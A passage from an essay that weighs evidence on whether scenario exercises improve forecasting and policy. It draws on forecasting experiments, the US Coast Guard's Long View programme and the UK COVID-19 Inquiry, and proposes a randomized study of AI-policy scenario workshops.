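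Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 40% chance into about 25%. But change would still look too likely, because the exercise inflated the estimates for futures that involved change more than for those in which things stayed the same. In an AI exercise, a take-off or a market crash might gain more credibility than steady progress. Participants in an unweighted exercise don't give probabilities, so the organisers would have no total from which to detect the inflation.

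The experiments seem to disagree partly because working through a scenario makes an unfamiliar outcome easier to believe in. Participants then widen their estimates when researchers ask for a range, which looks like humility, but when asked for the probability of each outcome, they give numbers that add up to more than 100%, which looks like confusion. Schoemaker saw the method as using one bias to counter another, because the appeal of a detailed story can draw an overconfident person out of a narrow view. That appeal can also mislead someone who was already open-minded.

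### Can training prevent the error?

A later experiment that Tetlock worked on suggests that scenario training can improve judgment. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities, but also to avoid overpredicting change or giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The forecasters then spent months on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

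The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). These are the first-year averages for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Working alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Working alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
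| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, forecasters given scenario training did better than those given no training, but worse than those given probability training. Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least information, and made no difference in the middle weeks. The researchers kept probability training for the second year and dropped the scenario course.

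Mellers and colleagues provide the best evidence that something like scenario work can improve judgment, because they randomly assigned forecasters and checked the forecasts against events. But they tested a 45-minute online course, which is very different from a day spent discussing Take-Off, and the forecasting questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, not years. The course also included warnings, so the experiment can't show whether forecasters benefited from those or from imagining futures. An AI governance body could easily include the warnings in its exercises either way.

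Scenarios may also help people judge the past. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock said that imagining how events could have gone differently counteracts hindsight bias, the tendency to forget how uncertain things looked at the time. That would be useful after an AI incident, when investigators must decide what a regulator could have known. Hindsight bias also matters for case studies, because officials who say an exercise prepared them for a crisis already know which crisis happened.

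### The Coast Guard before and after September 11

Better judgment helps an institution only if somebody acts on it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask in *False Dichotomy Alert* what a prudent US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

The US Coast Guard is perhaps the best-known case of a government agency that did act. J. Peter Scoblic, who also wrote *A Better Crystal Ball* with Tetlock, described its scenario programme in *Learning from the Future* (2020). In the late 1990s, the service's Long View project imagined five very different worlds about 20 years ahead. In one of them, Balkanized America, terrorists struck often and increasingly close to home. Teams of officers and civilians worked out what the Coast Guard would need in each world, and the organisers looked for strategies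 useful in most of them.

One such strategy was to identify and track every vessel approaching the United States, which would help against smugglers and polluters as well as terrorists. The Coast Guard had already worked out the idea when the attacks of September 2001 made it urgent. The service repeated the exercise in 2003, renamed it Evergreen, and has run it about every four years since.

The Coast Guard wrote the strategy before the attacks, so it can't have been invented in hindsight. It is harder to know what would have happened without Long View. The attacks led to new money, new laws and the service's move to the new Department of Homeland Security, and any coastal agency would have been under pressure to identify approaching ships. Some of the technology was already planned, too. In 2000 the International Maritime Organization had agreed to require large ships to carry transponders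 that broadcast their identity and position, largely to avoid collisions.

A project that produces several broad strategies is also likely to find that at least one of them suits later events. A fair test would count the strategies that proved useless and compare the Coast Guard with a similar agency that had no scenarios. The case does show that an operational service that handles emergencies every day can sustain such a programme for two decades. Scoblic attributes much of the value to that repetition, which one-off workshops can't provide.

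### Britain prepares for the wrong pandemic

In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with a disease once it had spread instead of stopping it from spreading. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials more or less abandoned it when they had to use it.

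The public risk register of 2017 allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. A planner who relied on those figures would have had little reason to prepare for a severe pandemic of anything except flu.

The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single "reasonable worst-case" scenarios and assess a wider range. This supports the argument for scenario sets only indirectly, because although one scenario served Britain badly, several might have done so too. Officials had already considered another scenario in 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Britain still had no large-scale contact tracing system when COVID-19 arrived. Exercise Cygnus, a much larger rehearsal for pandemic flu later in 2016, found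 that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, and the government left much of the resulting work unfinished.

So the failure was at least partly a failure to act. Wright and Goodwin cite the management scholars Bazerman and Watkins, who think many disasters are "predictable surprises" that go unprevented because the cost of prevention is immediate, its benefit is vague, and nobody gets credit for averting a disaster. Airlines, for example, probably wouldn't have paid for armoured cockpit doors before September 2001. Officials in 2016 could imagine a coronavirus outbreak, but they had to compete with every other department for money and staff. Some of the people who worked on pandemics later moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

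Experience could also explain why some countries did better. South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015 and strengthened its testing and contact tracing afterwards. If governments change policy after real outbreaks but not after imagined ones, scenario exercises may not help AI policy planners, who want to prepare before the first disaster. Tetlock and colleagues note that textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier, but also that governments can't prepare fully for every threat.

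The Inquiry's advice on follow-up may be more useful than its advice on scenarios. It says governments should publish a report within three months of an emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. Outsiders could then see whether anyone acted on the exercise's recommendations.

### Has an AI scenario changed a policy?

There is no public example, with enough detail to check, of a government changing an AI policy because of a scenario exercise. The Government Office for Science comes closest to claiming one. It writes that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that they are "in regular demand". It makes these claims without naming a department or policy, or citing an evaluation or audit.

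The claim that departments used the scenarios is quite believable, but "used" could mean quoting them in a briefing, holding a workshop that confirmed what everyone already thought, or dropping a bill that failed in the Open Frontier scenario. Only the last would show that the scenarios had affected a decision. Demand for workshops isn't good evidence either. Officials may ask for one because AI is a priority for their minister or because the help is free.

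The lack of examples doesn't prove that nothing changed. Officials normally advise ministers in confidence, and a department that tested a policy and then dropped it would have little reason to say so. The office could still publish how many tests were run and how many led to a change. It could also report whether any of the changes in the second set came from a department that had tried the first and found it inadequate.

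The evidence from other exercises is no better. Canada's 2026 AI strategy didn't address the security questions that dominated the Ottawa workshop. RAND's games have produced long lists of capabilities that players wanted, but the lists don't show which of these governments later built. Most of these exercises are recent and policy changes slowly, so some effects may still appear. However, these effects will be hard to distinguish from other influences on AI policy in 2026 unless someone recorded what each department planned before the exercises.

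### A study that could find out

A government could answer much of this question with an experiment. Suppose 160 policy teams, from several countries if necessary, are each drafting a measure on AI. Researchers first collect every draft, then randomly assign half the teams to a one-day scenario exercise. The other teams spend a day reviewing their policies without scenarios, because almost any policy might improve if its drafters reconsidered it, and the study should measure what the scenarios add.

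| What researchers want to know | How they could measure it |
|---|---|
| Did the exercise improve judgment? | Both groups forecast AI developments over the next year. Researchers score the forecasts and check that competing outcomes add up to 100%. |
| Did it change the policy? | Reviewers who don't know which teams had the exercise compare the drafts from before and three months after. |
| Did it improve preparation? | A year later, every team faces a surprise drill about an event that appears in none of the scenarios. |
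| Was it worth the cost? | Researchers record the staff time, and whether the changes made the policy slower or more expensive. |

The drill has to include an event outside the scenarios, since a team that has rehearsed a cyberattack will do better in a cyberattack drill. The useful result would be that the team also copes better with an event it has never discussed.

The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers hope to find. Suppose 20% of teams would change an important part of their policy after an ordinary review, and the exercise raises that to 40%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is about

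7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78,

which is why the example has 160 teams. If the exercise raised the figure only to 30%, each group would need about 290 teams, more than any one government is likely to have working on AI. Researchers should count teams, not officials, because colleagues who spend a day in the same room influence one another.

Officials who expect scenarios to help may object to denying them to half the teams. The organisers could draw lots to decide which teams do the exercise first and which do it later. If demand is as regular as the Government Office for Science reports, some teams probably have to wait anyway. The drill would have to take place before the second group does the exercise, because the comparison ends then. Because anyone can download the British scenarios, the experiment would test the facilitated workshop, not the document.

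This study could show whether the exercise leads officials to forecast better, write different policies and respond better to a surprise. Whether the exercise prevents catastrophes would remain unknown, since Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it might take centuries to learn who judges very rare events well. The researchers could report how many teams changed a measure but not which measures they changed, which would remove most of the reason for secrecy.
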